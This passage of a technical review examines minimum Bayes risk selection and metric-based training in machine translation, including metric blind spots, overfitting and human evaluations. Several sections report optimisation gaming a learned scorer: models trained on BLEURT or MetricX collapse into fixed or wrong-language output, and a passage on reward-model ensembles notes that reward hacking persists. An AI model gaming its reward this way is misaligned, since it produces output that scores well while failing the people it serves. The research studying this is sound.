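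With only four pseudo-references, MBR selection with COMET achieved 90% of its eventual gain in COMET score. Selection with BLEU or chrF did worse than the baseline even when scored by the same metric. Soetedjo and colleagues also computed an upper limit for each metric by picking the candidate that scored highest against the human reference. Without access to that reference, MBR selection with COMET achieved 75% of the possible gain in COMET score, while selection with BLEU achieved 5% of the possible gain in BLEU score.

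COMET's scores therefore seem to depend much more on the candidate than on the reference it is compared with. Part of this dependence may reflect real quality, which COMET can estimate from the source sentence, and part may reflect candidate-level error. The scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

Kamigaito and colleagues also found that adding pseudo-references soon stops improving translations. With 64 candidates for each English sentence, the German output had a COMET score of 85.7 with 4 pseudo-references and 85.9 with 8, and the score stayed at 85.9 up to 64. For one set of image captions, the BERTScore rose from 42.9 with 4 pseudo-references to 48.6 with 64 and was still rising at that point. Captions of the same picture may vary more than translations of the same sentence, so it probably takes more of them to estimate an average.

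They also averaged over eight copies of the metric, which they had trained from different random starting points. Averaging can cancel candidate-level errors that differ between the copies, but it raised the COMET score by at most 0.2 points with 64 pseudo-references, and scoring took more than five times as long. The copies shared their design and training data, so they probably shared many of their errors.

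### The number of candidates

Soetedjo and colleagues write that expanding the search space worsens overfitting because it adds more candidates that could score well through quirks of the metric. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, since every MBR run in their main comparison used 256 candidates.

Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the number of candidates. They used BEER, a trained non-neural metric, as the utility and tracked BLEU to detect overfitting. They translated between English and each of German, Romanian and Nepali. When the same samples served as candidates and pseudo-references, BEER and BLEU rose at similar rates as the pool grew from 30 to 405 samples.

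They then varied the two numbers separately, using 210 to 1,005 candidates and 10 to 200 pseudo-references. Increasing either one generally helped. BEER scores for every language pair were higher with 1,005 candidates and 100 pseudo-references than with 405 of each, despite fewer comparisons (100,500 instead of 164,025).

That result is measured in BEER, which was also the utility, but another of their experiments also reports BLEU, which the selection did not optimize. They compared a pool of 405 candidates with a mixed pool of 1,815, using 100 pseudo-references for the final choice in both cases. To save time, they first cut each pool to 50 candidates with a simple word-overlap score. For translation out of English, the larger pool raised BEER by 0.1 to 0.2 points and BLEU by 0.2 to 0.5. The larger pool also contained different kinds of candidates, so its size may not explain the whole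 gain.

Eikema and Aziz acknowledge that a utility may overrate some bad translations, but argue that a translation model is unlikely to assign them much probability. Low probability offers limited protection in a large pool, because 1,005 candidates would include a translation with a probability of one in a thousand 63% of the time. BEER and BLEU may have risen together because BEER has few such flaws, or because BLEU shares them. None of these studies varies only the number of candidates while using a neural utility and an independent judge.

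### How the samples are drawn

The sampling method determines which candidates are available for selection. Ancestral sampling draws each token from the model's full distribution. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Epsilon sampling drops every token whose probability is below a threshold *ε*. All of these methods can use a temperature *τ*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* before rescaling, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common.

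Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023) found in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* that the best sampling temperature depended on the size of the pool. They used BLEURT to select from up to 1,024 samples, which served as both candidates and pseudo-references. Low temperatures gave the highest BLEURT scores for small pools because, with few candidates, each needs to be reasonably good. Large pools generally did as well or better at higher temperatures because selection could discard the bad candidates and keep an occasional very good one.

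Selection could not make up for a very bad set of samples. At a temperature of 2, the average BLEURT score with 1,024 candidates was 45 for ancestral sampling, 65 for top-*k* and 70 for nucleus sampling. Epsilon sampling at the same temperature, with a threshold of 0.02, scored 79.6, the highest in the English-to-German comparison.

The threshold matters because a large vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens. At one step in an English-to-German translation, only five tokens had a probability of at least 0.02, and sampling from the full distribution would pick one of the others 21.4% of the time.

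Freitag and colleagues give the example of a German sentence that says a security service is monitoring a curfew. BLEURT selected a top-*k* sample about a guard watching "the area" and a nucleus sample about a guard watching "the premises", neither of which mentions the curfew. The wrong nouns had probabilities below 0.02, so epsilon sampling would have excluded them, and the epsilon sample that BLEURT selected kept the curfew.

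Eikema and Aziz recommend ancestral sampling for pseudo-references because it gives unbiased estimates of expected utility under the model, while nucleus samples and beam search outputs do not. Kamigaito and colleagues drew all their candidates by epsilon sampling and changed only the source of the 64 pseudo-references. For English to German, COMET was 86.2 with epsilon samples, 85.9 with ancestral samples and 85.8 with beam search outputs. For English to Russian, it was 87.7, 87.5 and 87.1. Epsilon sampling drops unlikely tokens, which probably brings the pseudo-references closer to what people would write, and this can outweigh the bias. COMET was both the utility and the evaluation metric here, though the general pattern in their analysis also held with BLEURT as the evaluation metric.

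### Removing noise from the table of scores

Soetedjo and colleagues propose cleaning the table of utilities before choosing a candidate. They first standardise it by subtracting the mean of all the cells and dividing by their standard deviation. This treats every cell alike, so it does not change the ranking. Then they apply singular value decomposition, which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength:

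$$M_{ij} = \sum_{c} \sigma_c\, a_c(i)\, b_c(j)$$

Here *σ* is the strength of a pattern, *a(i)* is the weight of candidate *i* and *b(j)* is the weight of pseudo-reference *j*. The method keeps only the one, two or three strongest patterns, rebuilds the table from them, averages each row and selects the candidate with the highest average. The strongest pattern accounts for about 76% of the variance in COMET's tables and 48% in BLEU's.

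With one pattern, the ranking depends only on *a₁(i)*, taking signs so that the pseudo-reference weights have a positive average. By the definition of the decomposition,

$$a_1(i) = \frac{1}{\sigma_1} \sum_{j} M_{ij}\, b_1(j)$$

so each candidate's new score is a weighted sum of its old ones. The method gives more influence to pseudo-references that fit the main pattern and less to the others, which leaves candidate-level errors in place.

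The table shows the change in the off-target average compared with ordinary MBR selection, with 256 pseudo-references.

| Utility | One pattern | Two patterns | Three patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | −0.085 | −0.119 | −0.042 |
| chrF | −0.116 | +0.060 | +0.014 |
| BLEURT | +0.210 | +0.124 | +0.063 |
| COMET | +0.010 | +0.032 | −0.003 |
| BERTScore | +0.086 | +0.039 | +0.060 |

The clearest gain was with BLEURT and one pattern. The BLEURT score fell by 1.0, about a seventh of what selection had gained, while BLEU rose by 0.56, about two fifths of what it had lost. The off-target average rose for 327 sentences, fell for 235 and did not change for the other 1,475. With COMET the changes were not statistically significant, and with BLEU the method made results worse at every setting.

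One failure with BLEU as the utility shows how much an overlap metric can miss. For a source question about paying "duties or customs", ordinary MBR selection chose a German sentence about fees or duties. Selection with the cleaned table chose a question about whether one has to pay "duties or duties". Both translations scored 14.5 on BLEU, but COMET fell from 94.1 for the first to 59.4 for the second.

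Soetedjo and colleagues argue that the patterns discarded for COMET and BLEURT are noise, because sentences whose tables lost more information tended to improve more. The evidence is weak. With one pattern and 256 pseudo-references, the correlation between information lost and off-target gain was 0.07 for COMET and −0.03 for BLEURT, and the method worked best with BLEURT.

They collected no human ratings, which they say was deliberate because they were studying overfitting rather than trying to improve translations for readers. But the case for the method with BLEURT rests partly on the recovery in BLEU, which is an improvement only if the earlier fall in BLEU reflected worse translations.

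### What a fall in BLEU can mean

BLEU can fall because a translation contains errors or because it uses valid wording that the reference doesn't. Freitag and colleagues found examples of both by asking professional translators to mark errors in the selected translations. Each major error counted 5 points and most minor ones 1 point, so a lower score is better. The table gives their results for English to German, where the MBR rows use epsilon sampling. The COMET scores come from an older version of the metric, which has a different scale.

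| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET | Human error score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 76.1 | 59.0 | 0.55 |
| Beam search | 37.1 | 74.4 | 58.0 | 1.36 |
| MBR, temperature 1 | 34.7 | 78.6 | 61.9 | 1.04 |
| MBR, temperature 2 | 27.5 | 79.6 | 60.0 | 1.26 |

Beam search had the highest BLEU and the most errors. A second human translation had by far the fewest errors but scored 5.6 BLEU points below beam search. Replacing beam search with MBR selection at temperature 1 lowered BLEU by 2.4 points but improved the translations. Much of that drop must therefore come from valid wording that doesn't match the reference translation.

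Raising the temperature to 2 lowered BLEU by another 7.2 points, and this time the translations got worse. BLEURT still rose by a point, a hidden error that would have led a developer who looked only at BLEURT to choose the worse setting. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the higher temperature exploits weaknesses in the utility. The result is also some evidence that a wider search can worsen overfitting, although the temperature change affected the pseudo-references as well as the candidates.

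A second learned metric does not always reveal a drop in quality. At the higher temperature, COMET and BLEU both fell in three of the four language directions, correctly indicating damage. For English to Chinese, however, COMET rose from 44.1 to 45.1, while BLEU fell from 29.6 to 26.6 and the human error score worsened from 3.61 to 4.40.

When Soetedjo and colleagues selected with BLEURT, BLEU fell by 1.4 points and COMET rose by 2.0. Freitag and colleagues also saw BLEU fall and COMET rise, both when MBR selection improved on beam search in German and when a higher temperature damaged the Chinese translations. The automatic scores are therefore compatible with either better or worse translations.

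## Experiments that look for known errors in the scoring function

Some translation mistakes are easy to count directly, whereas a fall in BLEU can't show whether a translation got worse. If the source has 1970 and the translation has 1980, a program can detect the error without judging the rest of the sentence. Researchers can therefore test a utility by selecting the candidates it scores highest and counting the mistakes in them. If one utility's selections contain more mistakes of some kind than another's from the same samples, the first utility penalises that kind too little.

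This method can prove that a scoring function has a flaw and that the flaw affects which outputs are selected. The harm the flaw does also depends on how often the model makes the mistake, which varies with the model, the language and the sampling method.

### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, applied the method to COMET. They trained one model to translate from English to German and another from German to English, then drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction. The samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references. The utilities were BLEU, chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) and two versions of COMET. COMET-DA (2020) was trained on overall quality ratings, and COMET-MQM (2021) was trained on ratings based on marked errors.

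For a sentence about someone who left a band in 1970, COMET selected a translation with the year 1980. In several cases like this, most of the samples had the right number, so the selected translation differed from most of its pseudo-references on that point but still had the highest average score.

The table shows F1 scores for numbers, compared with the source, and for people's names, compared with a human translation. A score of 100% would mean that all of them matched. The last row shows a version of COMET-DA that Amrhein and Sennrich retrained to fix the problem.

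| Output | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with COMET-DA | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
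| MBR with COMET-MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with retrained COMET-DA | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Human translations score below 100% partly because the program counts "15:00" as a mismatch for "3 pm". Amrhein and Sennrich therefore checked the flagged numbers in the MBR outputs by hand. They found that 4.4% of numbers were really wrong with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with COMET-DA and 16.6% with COMET-MQM.

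All four utilities selected from the same samples, so these differences come from the utilities. But there are no figures for random samples, so we can't tell whether COMET made wrong numbers more common than in the model's ordinary output or only removed fewer of them than BLEU did.

The pseudo-references caused some of COMET-MQM's errors on numbers. When Amrhein and Sennrich scored the same samples against two human translations instead, COMET-MQM's F1 scores for numbers rose by about nine points in each translation direction. COMET-DA's scores hardly changed, which suggests that better pseudo-references would not fix its weakness.

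### How little a wrong digit costs

Amrhein and Sennrich measured the weakness directly by changing one detail in a human translation and recording how far its average COMET-DA score against the 100 samples fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. Replacing a single digit lowered it by only 0.024 in English and 0.011 in German. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so a small difference in wording can easily affect the score more than a wrong year.

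The comparison is slightly unfair, because changing one letter of a noun usually produces a misspelling, while changing one digit produces another valid number. Replacing the whole noun or number avoids this problem, and the gap remained. A different noun lowered the score by 0.32 in English and 0.35 in German, while a different number lowered it by 0.06 and 0.04. BLEU, by contrast, penalised changed numbers more than changed nouns.

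Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET-DA on its original 640,000 examples plus about 61,000 translations with altered numbers or names. They lowered the human ratings of the altered translations by a fixed penalty. With the largest penalty, changing a number lowered the score by an average of 0.393, more than ten times as much as before and slightly more than changing a noun.

Retraining improved selection less than the sensitivity test suggests. From English to German, selecting with either BLEU or chrF++ still preserved numbers and names better than selecting with the retrained COMET. The sensitivity test used the same kinds of edit as the retraining, so it probably overstates how much retraining fixed COMET. Raising the share of altered examples above 10% gradually reduced the benefit.

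The retrained metric's correlation with human ratings of translation systems rose by only 0.006 on average. This correlation is the usual test of a metric, and it barely reflected a large change in how the metric scores translations with wrong numbers.

### Later metrics

Newer metrics have not clearly solved the problem. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) built *ACES*, a test set that covers 68 kinds of translation error. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) tried several ways of strengthening COMET, but only two of them, training on augmented data and adding word-level tags, beat the original's overall ACES score. In a later round of the test (*ACES*, 2023), an ensemble of xCOMET models scored 17.3 and COMET-22 scored 13.5, but the single model xCOMET-XXL scored only 11.6. Kovacs and colleagues give an example in which both MetricX and xCOMET select a fluent but inaccurate translation.

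*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested how recent metrics handle names. It kept each translation fixed, swapped names in the human reference, and checked whether the score rose when it should have fallen. This resembles MBR selection with a faulty pseudo-reference. In the segments with the fewest swapped names, the score rose 38% of the time with xCOMET-XXL and 30% with MetricX-24.

These rates may be too high. In the same segments, chrF rose by an average of 49 points. Swapping a name or two could hardly raise the overlap with an unchanged translation that much, so the altered references probably differed from the originals in other ways.

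### Gender

Reference-free translation metrics do much the same job as reward models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi, a metric from 2022, on a reward-model benchmark. On hard translation examples, CometKiwi matched the two best models for German and beat them for Chinese. Social bias in these metrics is therefore also relevant to reward models.

English often leaves a person's gender open where other languages have to mark it. "Academic", for example, has masculine and feminine forms in Italian. In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) used 11 reference-free metrics to score pairs of human translations that differed only in gender. Most of the metrics gave the masculine version a higher score. A filter that kept English-to-Italian translations scoring at least 0.8 on a large 2023 version of CometKiwi would keep 75% of the masculine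 versions and 63% of the feminine ones.

The effect on selected translations was much smaller. Zaranis and colleagues drew 50 candidates per sentence from a translation model and picked the one CometKiwi scored highest, which is best-of-*N* rather than MBR selection. They subtracted the number of matches with masculine references from the number with feminine ones. The result was −45.7 with greedy decoding, −46.8 with the 2022 version of CometKiwi, and −43.5 with the large 2023 version. Most of the imbalance was already in the translation model. Selection with the 2022 version widened it slightly, and selection with the 2023 version narrowed it.

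The 2023 version narrowed the imbalance even though it had the stronger masculine preference on the paired translations. Real candidates differ in many ways besides gender, and those differences can determine which one is selected. A bias found in a controlled test may therefore have little effect on selection, or even appear to have the opposite effect.

### Universal translations

Selection can expose a flaw only if the model's own samples trigger it. Training against a metric can expose flaws that selection misses, because each update changes what the model is likely to write. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned translation models to minimise expected loss, as speech researchers had done, but used a different metric as the loss in each run. They compared the outputs with human references in six language directions. Besides BLEU, BERTScore,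 BLEURT and COMET, they tested UniTE, another metric trained on human ratings, and BARTScore, which uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text.

The English-to-German model trained with BLEURT collapsed. During training, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. It produced the same German text about a well-located hotel with helpful staff for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a nearly identical text for another 386. This hotel review scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123", 0.90 against the single letter "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. It is an extreme case of candidate-level error because its score is high whatever the reference.

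Training with BLEURT caused severe drops in the other metrics when translating out of English, but not into English. Training with BARTScore failed in all six directions, and the resulting German-to-English model often just repeated "Mallorca!". BLEU, BERTScore, COMET and UniTE caused no such collapse, although training the English-to-German model with COMET lowered BLEU by 15%.

Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suggest that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias.

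Two remedies worked. The first mixed the BLEURT objective with ordinary training on the words of the human translation. When BLEURT had 40% or 60% of the weight, scores on the metrics trained on human ratings rose and scores on the others held steady. The second combined BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET, and the model then almost never gave the same output for two different test sentences. As Yan and colleagues acknowledge, comparing metrics cannot reveal a flaw that they all share, and combining them would not remove that flaw.

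### Why training finds worse errors than selection

The hotel text would almost never appear among a few hundred samples for a news sentence. Selecting from *N* candidates makes an output at most *N* times as likely, so a text the model writes once in a trillion attempts would be chosen from 1,000 candidates at most once in a billion.

Training compounds these increases because each round starts from the model the previous round produced. Choosing among 12 samples can raise an output's probability up to twelvefold, so eleven rounds could in principle raise a probability of one in a trillion to about 0.7. In practice, training usually reaches the final text through intermediate texts that each score a little higher, rather than by sampling it at the start.

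In *Breeding Machine Translations*, Jon and Bojar (2023) compared selection with a genetic algorithm, without any training. They started with 40 English translations for each of 150 Czech sentences. Selection picked the candidate with the highest score. The genetic algorithm repeatedly recombined translations, added, deleted or replaced words, and favoured the versions with the best scores. New words could come from a dictionary, so the algorithm could build sentences that the model would hardly ever write. The table uses UniTE and BLEU as off-target metrics.

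| Method | Metric optimised | Score on that metric | UniTE | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable candidate | None | – | 0.300 | 30.1 |
| Selection | COMET | 0.585 | 0.341 | 31.2 |
| Genetic search | COMET | 0.619 | 0.336 | 29.4 |
| Selection | Reference-free COMET | 0.384 | 0.327 | 29.5 |
| Genetic search | Reference-free COMET | 0.555 | 0.032 | 13.2 |

With the reference-free version of COMET, selection slightly improved the UniTE score, but genetic search with the same metric ruined the translations. In a related run with a full English word list, "Model was killed by chef" became "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". Selection could not have exposed this flaw because none of the 40 candidates resembled that output.

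Ordinary COMET, which compared each new text with the original translations, held up much better under the wider search. When Jon and Bojar scored texts by the sum of BLEU and the two versions of COMET, genetic search beat selection on UniTE (0.395 against 0.369). Searching outside the model's range is therefore harmful only if the metric has serious flaws there.

### Text in the wrong language

Recent work with MetricX-24 shows that the same error occurs in both selection and training. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter translation model with the reference-free form of MetricX-24 as its only reward. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. One Korean translation scored well although the task was to translate into Chinese.

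Giving the lowest possible reward to text in the wrong language reduced the share of such text to 4.0%. The translations were still too long, averaging 79 tokens against 62 for the references, until Liu and colleagues also rewarded word-by-word correspondence with the source. In an early experiment, a much smaller model learned to write every translation twice, because MetricX-24 can score a translation with or without a reference and treated the second copy as a reference.

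Selection made the mistake far less often, though with different models and languages. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used selection to produce reference translations for the WMT26 competition. It generated up to 26 candidates per document with seven models and kept the one with the best combined rank on MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected documents, but nine of these were Indonesian texts that it had mistaken for Malay, leaving 145 real errors (4.4%).

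This average rate comes from practical use, but the rate varies widely between languages. For 54 of 198 Kazakh documents, the selected text was in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. The same error occurred for 63 of 198 Belarusian documents, where the selected text was mostly in Ukrainian. Six language pairs had no such errors.

Kanojia and colleagues took the three top-ranked candidates for each document, scored each against the other two with COMET, and kept the one with the highest average. This consensus step removed only about half of the errors and left 74 real ones, partly because candidates in the same wrong language can raise each other's scores. A direct penalty for the wrong language removed every flagged case and worsened the average MetricX score by only about 0.05 on a 25-point scale.

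## Human ratings of selected translations

Counting wrong dates or names measures only a small part of translation quality, and automatic metrics can give conflicting scores for the rest. To find out whether selection improves overall quality, researchers pay people to read the selected translations.

### How raters score a translation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the most careful of the common rating methods. A professional translator compares the translation with the source and marks each error with a category and a severity. A major error adds 5 points, most minor errors add 1, and minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A segment's total ranges from 0 for a flawless translation to 25 for the worst. A sentence with one major mistranslation, one slightly awkward phrase and a misplaced comma would score 6.1. The error scores in the epsilon-sampling experiments use the same weights.

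MetricX predicts scores on the same scale, which makes it easy to compare a gain in MetricX with what raters see.

### Early results in favour of selection

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) were the first to use neural metrics as utilities for minimum Bayes risk selection, in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*. They pointed out three things that could go wrong: the model's samples might be poor substitutes for human references, the utility might be unreliable when it scores against such samples, or the candidates it scores highly might look bad to people.

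Automatic scores can test the first two. For English to German, every sentence had two human translations. Candidates selected for the highest BLEURT score against one human translation scored 0.774 against the other. Candidates selected by MBR, which used no human translation, scored 0.789 against that same reference. By BLEURT's measure, a thousand samples from the model were a slightly better guide than one person's translation. Human ratings were needed to check whether the translations BLEURT favored were actually better.

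The translation model had 375 million parameters and translated news between English and German. For each sentence, the same 1,000 unfiltered samples served as candidates and pseudo-references. Nine professional translators rated the outputs, four for German and five for English. YiSi is a metric that compares word embeddings without training on human ratings. The BLEU and BLEURT columns in the table are for English to German.

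| Output | BLEU | BLEURT (newer version) | Human error score, English to German | Human error score, German to English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 | 0.447 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 | 0.307 |
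| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 | 0.272 |

German translations selected with either version of BLEURT were significantly better than those from beam search, with error scores 18% to 23% lower, even though BLEU fell by up to 9 points. English translations also improved, but not significantly. The newer BLEURT scored its own selections higher than the older version's, but raters slightly preferred the older version's selections in German.

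Both accuracy and style improved. With the newer BLEURT, major errors in German fell from 151 to 98 for inappropriate terminology, 70 to 58 for mistranslation, 66 to 46 for awkward style, and 18 to 7 for omissions.

The translations selected with the newer BLEURT were also very different from beam search output, with a BLEU overlap of only 40, compared with 77 when BLEU was the utility. Selection with BLEU mostly returned small variations on the beam search output, which limited how much it could improve or harm the translations.

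Freitag and colleagues ran two cheaper tests in which three professional translators rated German output from 0 (worst) to 6 (best). One compared MBR selection with best-of-1,000, which used two reference-free versions of COMET as scorers. Beam search scored 4.47 and MBR selection with BLEURT 4.67, but best-of-1,000 scored 4.05 with the 2020 version of COMET and 3.44 with the 2021 version. Some of the best-of-1,000 translations had nothing to do with the source. This fits the theoretical prediction that MBR selection protects against rare bad samples, but the two methods also used different scorers, so averaging may not explain the whole gap.

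The other test used a weaker model with 93 million parameters. MBR selection raised its BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. A developer who relied on BLEURT would have seen a small improvement and missed the large drop in human-rated quality.

BLEURT was 79.0 when the strong model supplied both the candidates and the pseudo-references. It fell to 76.2 when the weak model supplied only the pseudo-references, and to 73.0 when the weak model supplied only the candidates. This suggests that weak candidates did more of the damage than weak pseudo-references, although the translators rated neither mixture.

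In the later epsilon-sampling experiments, professional raters also preferred MBR selection to beam search when the samples were drawn at a temperature of 1. By 2023, raters in two studies had preferred selection with a learned metric, provided that the model was good and the samples were not too random.

### A stronger model and a worse result

Kovacs and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model that Google released in December 2023. They drew 128 samples per segment and compared the selected translations with those from greedy decoding. Raters scored 400 segments in each of six language pairs, with one rater per segment.

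Human raters did not generally score selection with a single metric higher than greedy decoding, and in some language pairs they scored it significantly lower. Yet selection with MetricX cut the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.656, which would correspond to almost one fewer minor error per segment. Other learned metrics also failed to reflect the human ratings, including some that seemed unrelated to the utility.

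Noise in the ratings can't explain such a large gap. Suppose the difference between the error scores of two translations of the same segment has a standard deviation of 4 points, which is a high estimate for mostly good translations. The average over 400 segments then has a standard error of 0.2, so a true improvement of 0.92, the size indicated by the MetricX scores, would be more than four standard errors from zero. Noise could easily hide an improvement of 0.1 or 0.2 in one language pair.

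In one example, a Chinese phrase meant "not yet", and MetricX and xCOMET both gave the higher score to a wrong translation, "don't have it in stock". The wording is natural, so someone who can't read Chinese would have no reason to doubt it, but the source doesn't mention stock. A translator who marked this as one major error would give it 5 error points, while a clumsy but correct translation with two minor errors would get 2. Averaging over pseudo-references might not help, because if some of the samples say "we don't have it yet", the wrong translation shares most of its words with them.

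Kovacs and colleagues offer three explanations for why their results were less favourable than the earlier ones. One is that their base model was better. When greedy decoding makes few errors, selection has less to fix, and the real differences between candidates are smaller relative to the metric's errors. The earlier German-to-English results fit this explanation, since beam search had an error score of only 0.345 and the gain from selection was not significant.

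A good baseline explains why there was no gain, but not why some selected translations were significantly worse than greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues also beat greedy decoding when they selected with several metrics at once, so Gemini's samples did contain better translations that selection with a single metric missed. A better model doesn't always make selection less useful either, because in the 2021 experiments selection harmed only the weaker model's translations. Selection with a learned metric may help most with models of moderate strength, whose samples are mostly sound but whose usual output still has obvious faults.

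The second explanation is that the selected translations gained fluency and lost accuracy. The stock example fits this explanation, as do the blind spots for numbers and names. Under MQM this is a poor trade, because one major mistranslation cancels out five minor improvements in style. In the 2021 ratings, however, selection with BLEURT reduced both mistranslations and awkward phrasing, so selection does not always trade accuracy for fluency. It may do so only when a model is already fluent and most of its remaining errors are in meaning, and a handful of examples can't show how often that happens.

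The last explanation is that a utility such as MetricX compares translations with each other and doesn't use the source text. This must matter in some cases, because a metric without access to the source can't detect that "stock" is missing from it. But xCOMET does use the source, and it ranked the same wrong translation higher. The reference-free versions of COMET compared translations only with the source, and in 2021 they selected worse translations than beam search did. Access to the source helps only if the metric has learned to check a translation's meaning against it.

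### Selecting with several metrics

Kovacs and colleagues tested combining utilities as a remedy. They ranked the candidates under each metric, averaged the ranks, and returned the candidate with the best average. Raters preferred these translations to those from greedy decoding (*p* < 0.001).

If *r_k(h)* is the rank of candidate *h* under metric *k*, and there are *K* metrics, the rule is

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_h \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(h)$$

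Ranks can be combined even though the metrics use different scales and lower scores are better for some. They also limit the influence of any one metric, because a metric that greatly overrates a candidate can only rank it first.

Suppose five metrics all rank a sound translation tenth. A fluent mistranslation ranks first under one metric and sixtieth under the other four. Its average rank is 48.2, so it loses to the sound translation. If four metrics instead share the flaw that favors the mistranslation and rank it first, while the fifth ranks it fortieth, its average rank is 8.8 and it wins.

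Averaging over metrics, unlike averaging over pseudo-references, can reduce candidate-level error, because each metric has its own *a(h)*. The earlier formula for correlated errors applies, with metrics in place of pseudo-references. If each metric's *a(h)* has a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging five metrics reduces that to 0.022 when the errors are independent. When their correlation is 0.75, it falls only to 0.045, a reduction of about a tenth.

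Learned metrics probably share many errors, because developers train them on similar human ratings and often start from similar language models. Kamigaito and colleagues gained almost nothing by averaging eight retrained copies of COMET. An ensemble of metrics with different designs should do better. Adding an overlap metric may help because it makes different errors, even though it measures quality less accurately overall. However, it also makes the ensemble less accurate where a good translation uses unexpected words.

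Experiments with reward models show the same pattern. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) combined several reward models into ensembles, which they used to rerank responses and to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. In some ensembles, the models differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. In others, they also differed in the seed for pretraining, the much longer first stage. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and varying the pretraining seed helped more.

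Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found several flaws that every member of the ensemble shared, so averaging could not remove them. They also found that aligning a model to one reward model could fail to improve its score under another, even when both had learned from the same data. Two scorers can therefore disagree about whether a model has improved and still share some flaws. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a way to merge specialised parts of a reward model, cites work in which ensembles of models with separate small trained adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in a final linear layer. It also cites other work that stresses diverse reward signals.

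Ensembles also make evaluation harder. Once a developer has used most of the available metrics to select translations, few metrics are left to evaluate them independently, so the case for Kovacs and colleagues' ensemble rests on human ratings.

### What happened in translation competitions

In the annual WMT competition, teams enter complete systems, and the organisers rank them first with metrics and then with human ratings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, told participants that the human ranking would replace the automatic one. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the metrics might favour systems that used MBR decoding or reranking with quality metrics.

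In 2024 the translation company Unbabel entered Tower-v2, a 70-billion-parameter model that used MBR selection with COMET. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* reports that it came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in the human evaluation. The organisers' automatic ranking combined MetricX with CometKiwi and excluded the version of COMET that Tower-v2 had used, but this was not enough to make it match the human ratings.

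In 2025 the organisers broadened the automatic ranking, which for most languages combined two AI judges with the metrics MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi. They hoped the judges would reduce the bias toward reranked output, but some teams had used the same judging method as a reward model. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first automatically in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the organisers had only prompted to translate, won in 14 pairs.

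Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system. Among entries with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, it was in the winning group for 10 language pairs, the most of any system. Its ranks show that the metrics overrated it relative to its rivals, but not whether training, selection or some other choice was responsible.

Several teams with smaller entries reported using MBR selection or reranking their candidates with a reference-free metric. The table gives each entry's best official rank in any language pair, shown as a range where systems were too close to separate.

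| Entry | Base model | Selection | Best official rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wenyiil | Qwen 3, 14B | MBR and reference-free metrics | 1–3, English to Ukrainian |
| Yolu | Qwen 3, 14B | MBR | 7–8, English to Estonian |
| SRPOL | EuroLLM 9B and NLLB 3B | Reference-free metrics | 12–15, English to Estonian |
| Laniqo | EuroLLM 9B | MBR and reference-free metrics | 12–17, English to Estonian |
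| RuZH-Eole | TowerPlus 9B | Reference-free metric | 17–18, English to Chinese |

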